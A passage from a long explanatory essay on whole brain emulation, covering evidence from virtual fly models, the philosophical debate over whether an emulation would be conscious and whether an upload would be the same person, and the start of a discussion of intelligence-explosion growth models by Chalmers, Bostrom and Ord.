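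The sphinx differs somewhat from Eon's work. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, but Eon describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. In both projects, something other than the connectome produced the leg movements. A virtual fly can move realistically without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies, controlled by an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

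Behaviour is much better evidence of general intelligence than of a successful emulation. Most definitions of general intelligence judge a machine by what it can do, whereas an emulation has to do things for the same reasons as the original brain. Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, especially behaviour as simple as walking towards food.

A better test would compare the model's internal activity with recordings from a living brain, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular. Carboncopies asks, for example, whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one. Researchers could also silence the same neuron in the model and in a living animal and check whether both change in the same way. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests replacing the connectome with random connections to see whether the model still produces the behaviour.

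Shiu and colleagues had already run some of these tests in 2024. Besides shuffling the connections, they used the model to predict which neurons a fly needs to start drinking water. They silenced six of these neurons in real flies, and five mattered. Although their paper doesn't show a walking fly, it is therefore better evidence for brain emulation than Eon's video.

These tests would show that a model works like a fly's brain in general. Uploading a particular fly would also require evidence that the model had that fly's memories and peculiarities. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, an emulation of an individual should have activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, and should keep most of the original's memories and skills. These tests could not settle whether such an emulation would be conscious, or whether it would be the same individual.

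### What money can buy and what it can't

Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra money to help most where the obstacle was scanning capacity or computing power, because it could buy more microscopes, storage and chips. Checking traced neurons for errors used to require a vast amount of human labour, but better AI has greatly reduced the number of errors. Zanichelli and colleagues now think it is economically feasible to map whole cubic millimetres of mammalian brain.

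Nobody knows which biological details a brain emulation needs, or how to reliably predict a neuron's behavior from its structure. More money would pay for more experiments on these questions, but it couldn't guarantee answers. There is also no agreed standard for judging whether an emulation is faithful.

Physics may also limit recording the activity of a whole mammalian brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say a key challenge for the coming decade is to go from recording a million neurons at once to 100 million, more than a mouse has. They warn that physical limits may eventually stop this number from increasing further, and they expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

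They therefore recommend studying smaller animals first. In worms, flies and young zebrafish, scientists can hope to measure both the wiring and the activity, and learn the rules by which the wiring determines the activity. They could then apply those rules to a wiring map of a mouse or a person. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the rules also holding for mammals, and nobody knows whether they do.

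Dates for a mouse or human emulation are therefore little better than guesses. According to the *Preserving Hope* essay, before Eon's announcement many fly neuroscientists thought uploading even a fly was probably decades away. A mouse would be harder to emulate, and a person harder still, so on that view a human emulation is unlikely in the next few decades.

This estimate could be too pessimistic for two reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large investment might speed up the field considerably. Much more capable AI might also do some of the missing neuroscience, in which case AGI would come before uploading and help bring it about.

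## Whether a brain emulation would be conscious

Suppose neuroscientists solve all these problems and build an emulation that behaves exactly as a particular person would. It tells her jokes, says it is worried about her children and complains of back pain, but it might not experience anything. Philosophers usually follow Thomas Nagel in calling a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. By this definition, a bat is probably conscious and a stone probably isn't.

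In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) divides theories of consciousness into two camps. Functionalists think mental states depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of, so an emulation with the right organisation would be conscious. Biological theorists think only biological systems can be conscious. If they are right, the woman's emulation would still tell her jokes but feel nothing.

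Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody has any idea how silicon could produce experience, but nobody has any idea how neurons do it either. He knows of no difference in principle between the two that would explain why only neurons can.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment about "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues roughly as follows:

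1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, organised in exactly the same way, would have no experiences.
2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal just as the neuron would have. They then replace another, and continue until no neurons remain.
3. Each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced, so the person's behaviour never changes.
4. The person is conscious at the start and, by assumption, not at the end. Experience must therefore either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
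5. Both of these are very implausible.
6. The assumption in step 1 is therefore probably false. Experience stays throughout, and the silicon copy is conscious.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could end a person's whole experience of colour and sound, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Surgeons could even trace the change to a few molecules inside the neuron. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

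He argues against fading by imagining Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a pale pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Joe is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. When experience fades in ordinary cases, such as falling asleep, a person's abilities fade too, but Joe can still tell apart every shade he could before.

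The philosopher John Searle suggested that the patient might realise she was going blind and want to cry out, but hear her own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that a new thought such as "I'm going blind" would require some change in what her brain was doing, but her remaining neurons behave exactly as they would have without the surgery.

Even if the copy is conscious, it might see blue where the person saw red. Chalmers argues against this too. If the colour changed from red to blue over the whole process, replacing some tenth of the brain would have to make a noticeable difference. Surgeons could install a silicon backup for that tenth, with a switch. Flicking the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, but the person would never notice, however carefully she looked. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation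 in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, accuse Chalmers of equivocating. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now thinks the fading argument is stronger than this one.

### What a critic has to deny

Chalmers does not claim to have proved functionalism. A critic can accept that Joe is wrong about his own experience, since some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is as good as anyone's. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe is impaired too, because his introspection gives the wrong answers. If Chalmers insists that Joe must be healthy because his brain is organised like a healthy one, he is assuming that only organisation matters, which is what he set out to show.

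Mogensen instead denies that experience would have to either vanish or fade. He compares the brain to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a statue of anyone else. Similarly, Joe would never have a pink experience in place of a red one. It would become indeterminate whether he had the original vivid experience, and eventually he would have none. At no stage would Joe be definitely conscious and badly wrong about what he was experiencing.

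This position is consistent, but it requires two further claims. Suppose the surgeons begin with the neurons that handle vision and leave those for hearing alone. If consciousness needs neurons, we would expect Joe to lose his sight, keep his hearing, and wrongly believe that he can still see. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the activity behind hearing is conscious only as part of a pattern across the whole brain, so Joe cannot lose one sense and keep the other. He also has to accept that consciousness has borderline cases. Chalmers finds that idea counterintuitive, but it is plausible given how gradually conscious animals must have evolved from unconscious ones.

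Someone could also reject step 2 and say that no chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers's conclusion would still stand, because he claims only that a silicon copy with the same organisation would be conscious if such a copy were possible. But the conclusion would be much less useful to anyone hoping to upload.

### The Chinese room and simulated rain

A brain emulation would normally be a program running on a computer. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he gives answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand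 Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and did everything in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that he would share any understanding his mental calculations produced. A functionalist can say that his head would contain two minds, and that the English-speaking one wouldn't know what the other was thinking.

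Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is essentially whole brain emulation. He pictured a man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese.

Chalmers's replacement argument leads to the opposite conclusion. In one version of the thought experiment, surgeons replace each neuron with a tiny person who does its job, instead of with a chip. These people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one person does every job using a huge number of paper records. If experience does not vanish or fade at any stage, the final system is conscious, although that person need not share its experiences.

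This sounds ridiculous, but our intuitions about a system on this scale may be unreliable. By the previous section's estimate, emulating one second of a human brain's activity could take 3 × 10^17 operations. A clerk who did one operation a second would need about 10 billion years. Chalmers also points out that 100 billion neurons do produce experience, even though that seems just as strange.

Searle also argues that a simulation need not have the properties of the thing it simulates. A simulated rainstorm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. Chalmers agrees about the rain but notes that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on what a thing is made of, while others depend only on its organisation, and a good enough simulation preserves the second kind. The rainstorm example doesn't show which kind consciousness is, so Chalmers needs the replacement argument to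 show that it depends on organisation.

Searle accepted that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and that it might use a different chemistry. But he denied that a program could supply those powers.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a more precise reason for thinking that hardware matters. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a unified whole, which is measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). A system in which signals only travel forwards has a Φ of zero, because its later parts never affect its earlier ones.

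Φ depends on the physical machine, not on the program it runs. Each transistor in an ordinary processor connects directly to only a few others, and this wiring is the same whether the computer is emulating a brain or calculating a payroll. Tononi and another neuroscientist, Christof Koch, therefore argue that even a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer would experience almost nothing, but that hardware with physical connections like a brain's could be conscious.

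On this theory, replacing neurons with chips could preserve consciousness if the chips affected one another as the neurons had. The disagreement with Chalmers begins when fewer and fewer components take over the work, as his tiny people do. Φ would then fall while the system's behaviour stayed the same. Functionalists can reply that this brings back the original problem, since a defender of the theory has to accept that at some stage experience would either vanish suddenly or fade without the system noticing.

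The theory also implies that a large enough network of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014. Tononi accepted that such simple systems could be conscious, which many people find incredible. Anyone who finds that harder to believe than a conscious emulation has a good reason to doubt the theory.

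### Consciousness as a biological process

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that consciousness depends on being alive, though perhaps not all living systems are conscious. He allows that life need not be based on carbon, and he does not rule out a conscious machine. He thinks one becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

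Much of his case is that what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is made of. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by passing freely through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. Some of the electrical spikes that neurons send also seem to protect the cell from harmful chemicals, in addition to carrying signals.

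Seth also argues from energy use. Computers can run the same software on different machines only because they constantly correct errors, which takes a lot of power. Brains use far less power, so he infers that if they compute at all, their computations probably cannot be separated from the tissue that performs them.

Someone building an emulation could add the missing biology. When the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt, Chalmers replied that simulating the chemistry behind this would take more detail but raise no new problem in principle. He also points out that the molecules in our brains are always changing. If experience depended on such details, our experience might be changing all the time without our noticing.

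The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that consciousness may depend on something the brain does other than computation. Digestion, for instance, is a function that requires particular materials, and no program can digest a meal. Exact timing may also matter in a brain, but an algorithm specifies only the order of its steps, not how long they take. Continuous electrical fields may matter too. If Piccinini is right, uploading to an ordinary computer could fail to produce a conscious mind even if functionalism is true.

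Functionalists can best reply by asking whether these features affect how neurons behave. If they do, an emulation must reproduce their effects, or it will not behave like the person. If they don't, engineers could leave them out without changing anything the person does or says, and Joe's problem arises again. This reply is strong if Chalmers's argument works, but it will not persuade someone who thinks experience is like digestion, because even a perfect model of the stomach's behaviour does not digest food.

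Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, makes a similar comparison with photosynthesis. A computer can simulate every reaction in a leaf without producing any sugar, and he thinks consciousness is probably a biological process like this. He also argues that uploading relies on a kind of dualism, since it treats the mind as something that can leave the brain. Searle had made the same charge against AI researchers. The charge seems unfair to functionalists, who think that a mind could move from one physical system to another, as a song can be copied from a record to a hard drive, but that it always needs some physical system to run on.

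Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine might have whatever matters for consciousness without being alive.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

All these theories predict that a perfect emulation, if asked whether it was conscious, would answer as the original person would have. Its answers would therefore be no evidence for one theory over another. Recording its internal activity would not help much either, because a good emulation would match the brain's pattern of activity as well as its behaviour.

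An emulation's claim to be conscious would deserve more weight than a chatbot's, because it would come from the same processes that lead a person to describe feelings. But someone with a biological theory of consciousness can say that those processes explain only why people describe feelings, and that the feelings themselves come from living tissue.

Replacing part of one's own brain would not settle the question either. Suppose a scientist has part of her visual system replaced with silicon and switches back to her own neurons an hour later. If the chips worked properly, the rest of her brain would have received the usual signals and stored the usual memories. She would remember an hour of normal sight even if she had experienced none of it. Chalmers acknowledges that we already know what a person in such an experiment would report.

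The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith expects that replacing living parts of the brain with silicon would inevitably change how the brain works and how the person behaves. If every attempt at the experiment caused such changes, this would be evidence that silicon cannot do a neuron's job. A successful replacement would show that silicon can do the job, but not that the resulting brain was conscious.

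To tell whether a brain emulation was conscious, we would need a consciousness meter, and nobody knows how to build one. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper says that no existing theory of consciousness is good enough to justify trusting a measurement. Scientists could calibrate a meter on people by checking its readings against what they reported, but this would not show whether it also worked on computers. As Lienkaemper points out, predictions that held for human brains might not hold for machines.

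Chalmers expects that once friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and still behave normally, hardly anyone will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He is probably right about what people will believe, but they would be just as convinced if the replacements had ended their friends' conscious experience.

### Moral status and the decision to upload

Most people think it is wrong to torture a dog but not a teddy bear, because only the dog can suffer. If an emulation can suffer, then deleting it, running it without rest or using it for painful experiments could be as bad as doing the equivalent to a person. If it feels nothing, most of the reasons for protecting it disappear, although some philosophers would say it still deserves some moral consideration if it has goals and makes plans.

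Misjudging whether emulations are conscious could be serious in either direction. Emulations would be easy to copy, so a company that wrongly treated one as a tool could be mistreating a million within a week. If emulations felt nothing, giving them votes, property and expensive computers would take these things away from people who do feel. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, also expects disputes over consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds.

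Sandberg has proposed assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. This seems reasonable for early research, when there would be few emulations and caution would require little sacrifice. The question will probably arise first with emulated animals. Early emulations would also contain errors, and a faulty one might suffer in ways the original never did. Sandberg's rule becomes harder to follow once emulations are numerous and compete with people for money or political power.

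The decision to be uploaded depends partly on what the person would give up. A healthy 30-year-old who had her brain destroyed for scanning would be risking perhaps 50 years of life on a disputed theory of consciousness, while someone with a week to live would be risking much less. Both would also have to consider whether a conscious upload would be the same person. Even a conscious upload might not have a life worth wanting. Lienkaemper says that she is her body as much as her thoughts, and that she would not be alive in a meaningful sense if she existed only on a computer.

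If the chips worked perfectly, a patient whose brain was being gradually replaced would keep telling the surgeons that she felt fine, even if her experience was fading. Being able to stop if anything felt wrong might therefore not make gradual replacement safer.

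## Whether an upload would be the same person

Even if functionalists are right and an emulation would be conscious, someone deciding whether to upload would still want to know whether she would wake up in the computer or somebody else would, with her memories. Chalmers treats this as a separate question, because two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have the same kinds of experience as he does, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. An emulation with the right organisation might therefore be conscious without being the person whose brain it copied.

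### Three ways to upload Dave

Chalmers runs his arguments on a man called Dave. We can add that Dave is married and owns a house.

In destructive uploading, technicians slice and scan Dave's brain, which destroys it, and then start an emulation of it called DigiDave. DigiDave remembers Dave's wedding and asks to speak to his wife.

In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records everything needed for the upload without harming the brain. The result is two conscious beings. BioDave gets up from the scanner and goes home, while DigiDave wakes up in the computer. Both remember the same wedding and think they own the same house. When Chalmers wrote, no scanner capable of this was expected soon.

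In gradual uploading, artificial parts replace Dave's neurons, as in the argument about fading experience. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of his original brain each month, so none of it is left after 100 months. Dave can go to work throughout. Chalmers calls the result Dave100.

### What the main theories of identity imply

Biological theories say that a person survives only as long as a particular brain or living organism does. Psychological theories say that survival requires continuity of memory, character and other mental states, with earlier states causing later ones. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, divides psychological theories into two kinds. The narrow view requires the same brain, or whatever it has gradually turned into, to sustain these mental states. The wide view allows any causal route, including a scan and a computer file.

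Closest-continuer theories say that Dave is whichever later being is most closely related to him, as long as the relation is close enough.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that identity was not what mattered. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and both halves work well. The two resulting people cannot both be identical to him, because they would then be identical to each other. Yet neither has a better claim to be him, and it seems wrong to say that he died when both transplants succeeded. Parfit concluded that the man has a relation to both people, which he called R and which consists mainly of psychological continuity, and that we have reason to care about R whether or not identity comes with it.

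| Theory | Destructive | Non-destructive | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dave dies | Dave is BioDave | Depends on whether the brain or the whole organism matters |
| Narrow psychological | Dave dies | Dave is BioDave | Dave survives |
| Wide psychological | Dave survives | No clear answer, since both qualify | Dave survives |
| Closest continuer | Dave survives as DigiDave | Dave is BioDave | Dave survives |
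| Parfit | Dave keeps what matters | Dave keeps what matters, twice | Dave keeps what matters |

Weber points out that on the standard version of the biological theory, the brain is just one organ, so Dave could survive losing it through gradual uploading if the rest of his body stayed alive. He would then be a human animal with a silicon brain. If the procedure also moved all his thinking to a distant computer and his body died, he would presumably be dead on this theory.

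### The argument that Dave dies

Chalmers's pessimistic argument starts from non-destructive uploading:

1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in non-destructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Most people would accept the first premise. BioDave has the same body and brain as before, and it is natural to think he keeps the house and the marriage because he is Dave. If the technicians then offered to kill BioDave painlessly because DigiDave was running well, he would surely refuse.

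Massimo Pigliucci rests his case on the second premise, that destroying a brain cannot turn a copy into the original. According to a review of the debate published by IEET, a technology think tank, he argues that if destructive uploading differs from non-destructive uploading only in destroying the original, it must be suicide or murder. The review objects that Chalmers had already made the same argument, and that Pigliucci ignores gradual uploading, the case Chalmers is most hopeful about.

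A closest-continuer theorist can reject the second premise, because DigiDave has a rival in one case and none in the other. But Dave's survival then depends on events that have nothing to do with DigiDave. Suppose the technicians believe they have destroyed Dave's brain, but it is still alive in the next room. On this theory, DigiDave is not Dave. If the brain dies overnight, the theory seems to imply that DigiDave becomes Dave while he is asleep, which few people would find easy to believe about themselves.

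An optimist can also treat non-destructive uploading as a case like Parfit's divided brain, in which both successors preserve what matters in Dave's survival. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply. It explains why destructive uploading need not be as bad as death, but it doesn't settle which successor would own Dave's property.

### The argument that Dave survives

The optimistic argument starts from gradual uploading:

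1. Replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain with parts that do the same job leaves him the same person as he was a month earlier.
2. If this is true every month, Dave100 is Dave.
3. Therefore, Dave survives gradual uploading.
4. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives when the whole replacement happens at once.
5. Therefore, Dave survives instant destructive uploading.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who rejects the first premise must say that some month's replacement kills Dave. Chalmers would then ask which tenth of that month's replacement killed him, and keep dividing until he reached a single neuron. But our neurons die all the time, so if losing one could end a person, we might already have died without noticing.

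A critic can say instead that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly over the 100 months. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be killing us slowly too. But the body replaces living tissue with more living tissue. A biological theorist can consistently say that we survive this but would not survive having our tissue replaced with silicon.

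Chalmers has another argument that Dave100 survives, which assumes that Dave stays awake. Replacing one neuron does not interrupt his stream of consciousness, so a single stream runs through the whole process, and a person whose stream of consciousness never breaks has survived. The philosopher Barry Dainton holds a similar view and concludes that gradual uploading preserves identity but destructive uploading does not.

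Dreamless sleep is a problem for any view of this kind, since it also interrupts the stream of consciousness. Dainton answers that a sleeper survives if his experiences before and after sleep would have belonged to one stream had he been conscious in between. Chalmers is not sure this works, because staying awake might itself change who survives.

The fourth premise makes the argument relevant to destructive uploading. If Dave survives a replacement that takes 100 months, he presumably survives one that takes hours, and it is hard to see why minutes or seconds would be different. Replacing everything at once is the limit of this series.

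### Where the arguments collide

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, so at least one of them has a false premise. Each starts from a case where the answer seems fairly obvious and claims that the same answer applies to destructive uploading. The pessimist says it does not matter whether the original brain is still there, while the optimist says it does not matter how fast the replacement happens.

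If speed does matter, Dave could survive gradual uploading and die in destructive uploading. Weber calls this position selective optimism, and he starts with the example of a car. If a mechanic replaces its parts one by one over many years, it is still the same car, but if the mechanic replaces every part overnight, it is a different car.

Weber's explanation is that a lasting object's earlier states must cause its later states through the object's own parts, and a new part needs time to become one of them. He imagines an object with 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 parts are old at any moment once the process is under way. At five parts per unit, 85 are old, and at ten, 70 are. If all 100 are replaced at once, no old parts remain to cause what the object does next, and the original no longer exists.

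Weber is replying to Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argue that either both kinds of uploading preserve the person or neither does. They estimate that replacing a brain at 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days. They reason that a slightly faster rate could hardly kill a patient who would have survived the slower one, and that repeated small increases eventually make the replacement instant. They then argue that instant replacement is equivalent to scanning a brain and building an artificial copy elsewhere, because the two differ only in how far the new neurons are from the old.

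Weber accepts that on his view there must be either an exact speed at which Dave stops surviving or a range of speeds at which there is no definite answer. He notes that we already accept something like this for cars, and that heaps of sand raise the same puzzle. But an indefinite answer is much harder to accept about oneself than about a car, because a patient wants to know whether she will wake up.

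His argument also assumes that a person cannot outlast their particular mental hardware. Someone who holds the wide psychological view will reject this assumption, and the car example gives them little reason to reconsider. Chalmers makes a related point about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank. Whether it is still the same ship may be a question about how to use the word "same", but whether we survive seems to be more than a question about wording.

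### Can a person jump to another place?

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that anyone could survive either kind of uploading. One of their objections, as Chalmers reports it in his reply to critics, is that a destructively uploaded person might move from Australia to the United States without passing through anywhere in between, and objects do not move that way.

Chalmers replies that some objects do jump from one place to another. A university can move to another town the moment its governors issue a decree, and a database can move to another computer while the original is erased, so no general rule about objects forbids such jumps. However, governors can decide where a university is because a university is partly a matter of convention, whereas no decree could settle whether Dave had survived.

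Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading also involves a jump, at the moment when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes into being. Chalmers says there is no such moment, because the system goes from 99 per cent biological to 98 per cent and so on, and any change of location happens one neuron at a time.

They also object that a gradual upload could go to two places at once, producing two continuations of one person. Chalmers doubts that this is as easy as it sounds, because each replacement part has to work together with the rest of Dave's brain, and a spare copy that has no effect on the brain is only a backup. If technicians did end up with two independent systems, the result would be another case of a divided person, and Parfit's puzzle about such cases arises even without uploading.

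### Both successors as the same person

Defenders of a view called branching identity hold that after non-destructive uploading, Dave's consciousness continues in both BioDave and DigiDave. The two then have different experiences and become different people, but each can truthfully say that he was Dave.

Part of the evidence comes from an operation for severe epilepsy that cuts most of the connections between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments, each half then seems to act on information that the other lacks. Patients can also survive the removal of either half. If cutting the connections leaves two streams of consciousness, both seem to have an equal claim to continue the original one. Scientists still dispute whether it does, so this evidence is weaker than its defenders suggest.

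The obvious objection to the branching view is that one thing cannot be identical to two. BioDave might have a toothache while DigiDave feels fine, so they are not the same person now. Defenders reply that survival means the continuation of consciousness, so one person can survive as two even though one cannot be identical to two. This brings them close to Parfit, and at least one critic thinks the branching view explains these cases no better than his does. Their main disagreement is that Parfit would not say there is any deep fact about where Dave's stream of consciousness goes.

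Some people who hold the branching view recommend destructive uploading because non-destructive uploading leaves behind a biological person who will still age and die. This advice is odd, since on their view non-destructive uploading gives Dave two futures, and destroying his brain takes one of them away.

Two other philosophers compare an upload to a copy of a book. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) argues that uploading loses the particular copy, or token, but preserves the type, and that this may make the loss acceptable. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is something abstract, like the text of a novel. The same person could then have many instances, just as a novel has many copies. Goldwater adds that the leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular thing, which would rule out uploading.

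### What philosophers think

A large survey of philosophers in 2020 included the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 27.46 per cent of the 1,016 who answered accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.23 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, and 18.80 per cent gave another answer. The figures add up to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one option.

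The same survey included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Opinion was much closer, at 35.24 per cent for survival and 40.06 per cent for death. Both machines destroy the original, so the difference probably has something to do with the upload being digital. The uploading question did not specify that the emulation would be conscious, so some respondents may have answered "death" because they doubted it would be. It also did not specify whether the replacement was sudden or gradual, which Chalmers and Weber think matters a great deal.

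Psychological theories of identity were the most popular, with 43.65 per cent, compared with 19.07 per cent for biological theories. Another 14.86 per cent thought identity was a further fact beyond body and psychology, as it would be if people had souls. Holding a psychological theory evidently does not commit someone to believing that an upload would be the same person. In an earlier survey in 2009, 22 per cent of those who held such a theory still thought that the teletransporter killed its passengers.

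### Emulation without transfer

The prediction that human minds will move into computers is partly a claim about technology and partly a claim about whether people would survive uploading. Suppose that by 2150 a company has destructively uploaded a million people, and every emulation has the right memories and character. On the wide psychological view, the company has moved those people into computers, while on the narrow view it has killed them and created a million new people. As with consciousness, interviewing the emulations would not show which view is right, because each would report that the procedure had worked.

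There may also be no fact about whether an upload is the same person. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that survival is a deep further fact, but more for the view that earlier and later people are only related in various ways, none of which has absolute importance. If the second view is right, someone who knew exactly what had happened to Dave's brain, memories and experiences would know everything there was to know. Whether the company had "transferred" him would depend on which of these relations people cared about. Chalmers suspects that if we came to care about our uploaded selves as we do about our future biological selves, uploading would be as good as ordinary survival.

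The order in which the two kinds of uploading arrive also matters. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before agreeing to destructive uploading. Many people expect the destructive kind to come first because it needs only a dead brain and very good microscopes. Gradual uploading needs devices that can replace billions of neurons in a living brain. The first successful emulations of people would therefore probably come from the method with the weaker case for preserving the person.

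People who arrange to have their brains preserved after death already have to choose between these theories. Companies offer to store the brain at low temperature, and customers can leave instructions about what to do with it. Nobody knows whether enough information survives the process. If enough does, someone who accepts the wide psychological view could reasonably ask for a scan as soon as the technology exists, while someone who thinks survival requires the original brain should ask for it to be kept until doctors can revive it.

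## How an intelligence explosion would work

A perfect emulation of Dave's brain would be exactly as intelligent as Dave, and scanning his brain in finer detail wouldn't improve it. An intelligence explosion needs each generation of machines to be more intelligent than the last, and writers since Good have tried to work out what would sustain this improvement and how fast it could become.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

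Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises, each of which holds only if nothing such as a war or a ban gets in the way:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.

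"Soon afterwards" means within decades, although Chalmers thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

The emulation and evolution arguments support the first premise. For the second, Chalmers argues that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can extend. A company that created it by training a neural network, for example, could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Some methods can't be extended. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, although emulated researchers running on fast computers might help to find a method that can be extended.

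The third premise is Good's argument. If people design the first machine that is more intelligent than they are, and it is better than they are at designing machines, then it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

The argument for an intelligence explosion relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total improvement will never exceed about 21 per cent. Chalmers raises this possibility himself, and many sceptical arguments are based on it.

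The thesis only has to be true of one type of AI, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The process could in principle start from a system well below human level, as long as that system was good at improving itself.

The argument also does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It could use programming ability instead, if better programmers could write programs that program even better than they do. The importance of an explosion in programming ability would then depend on which other abilities rose with it. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would rise than the ability to be happy.

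### Bostrom's formula

Chalmers's argument leaves the speed of the process open. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has a formula for it, which a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 6*, gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. If a company doubles its research effort but the remaining problems are twice as hard, progress continues at the same speed.

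Recalcitrance depends on the method. Better diet and public health have probably already brought most of the gains in human intelligence that they can, so further gains from them are hard. An AI might be much easier to improve. Its owner could buy more computers, and once it had learned to read well, it could quickly absorb everything on the internet. Today's language models have already used up much of the gain from reading the internet, since they learn from its text long before they reach human level.

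Optimization power would probably rise as AI neared human level, because success attracts money and researchers. Bostrom focuses more on the "crossover", the point at which the system itself starts to contribute most of the effort that improves it. From then on, any gain in the system's ability also increases the effort going into the next gain.

Many technologies contribute a little to their own improvement without being anywhere near this point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback loop too weak for anyone to notice.

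Bostrom thought the rise from human level to superintelligence would probably take minutes to years rather than decades. This is one of the most disputed claims in the book. In one of his mathematical examples, intelligence reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic, points out that Bostrom offered such equations "for illustration only" and expected physical limits to intervene.

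### Three kinds of growth

Economists usually model the same feedback with an equation that leaves less to the imagination. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes A for some measure of an AI system's capability. The equation is:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is how fast A is increasing, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much a more capable system speeds up progress. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r.

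The table shows what this means for three values of r. In each case A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| Year | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
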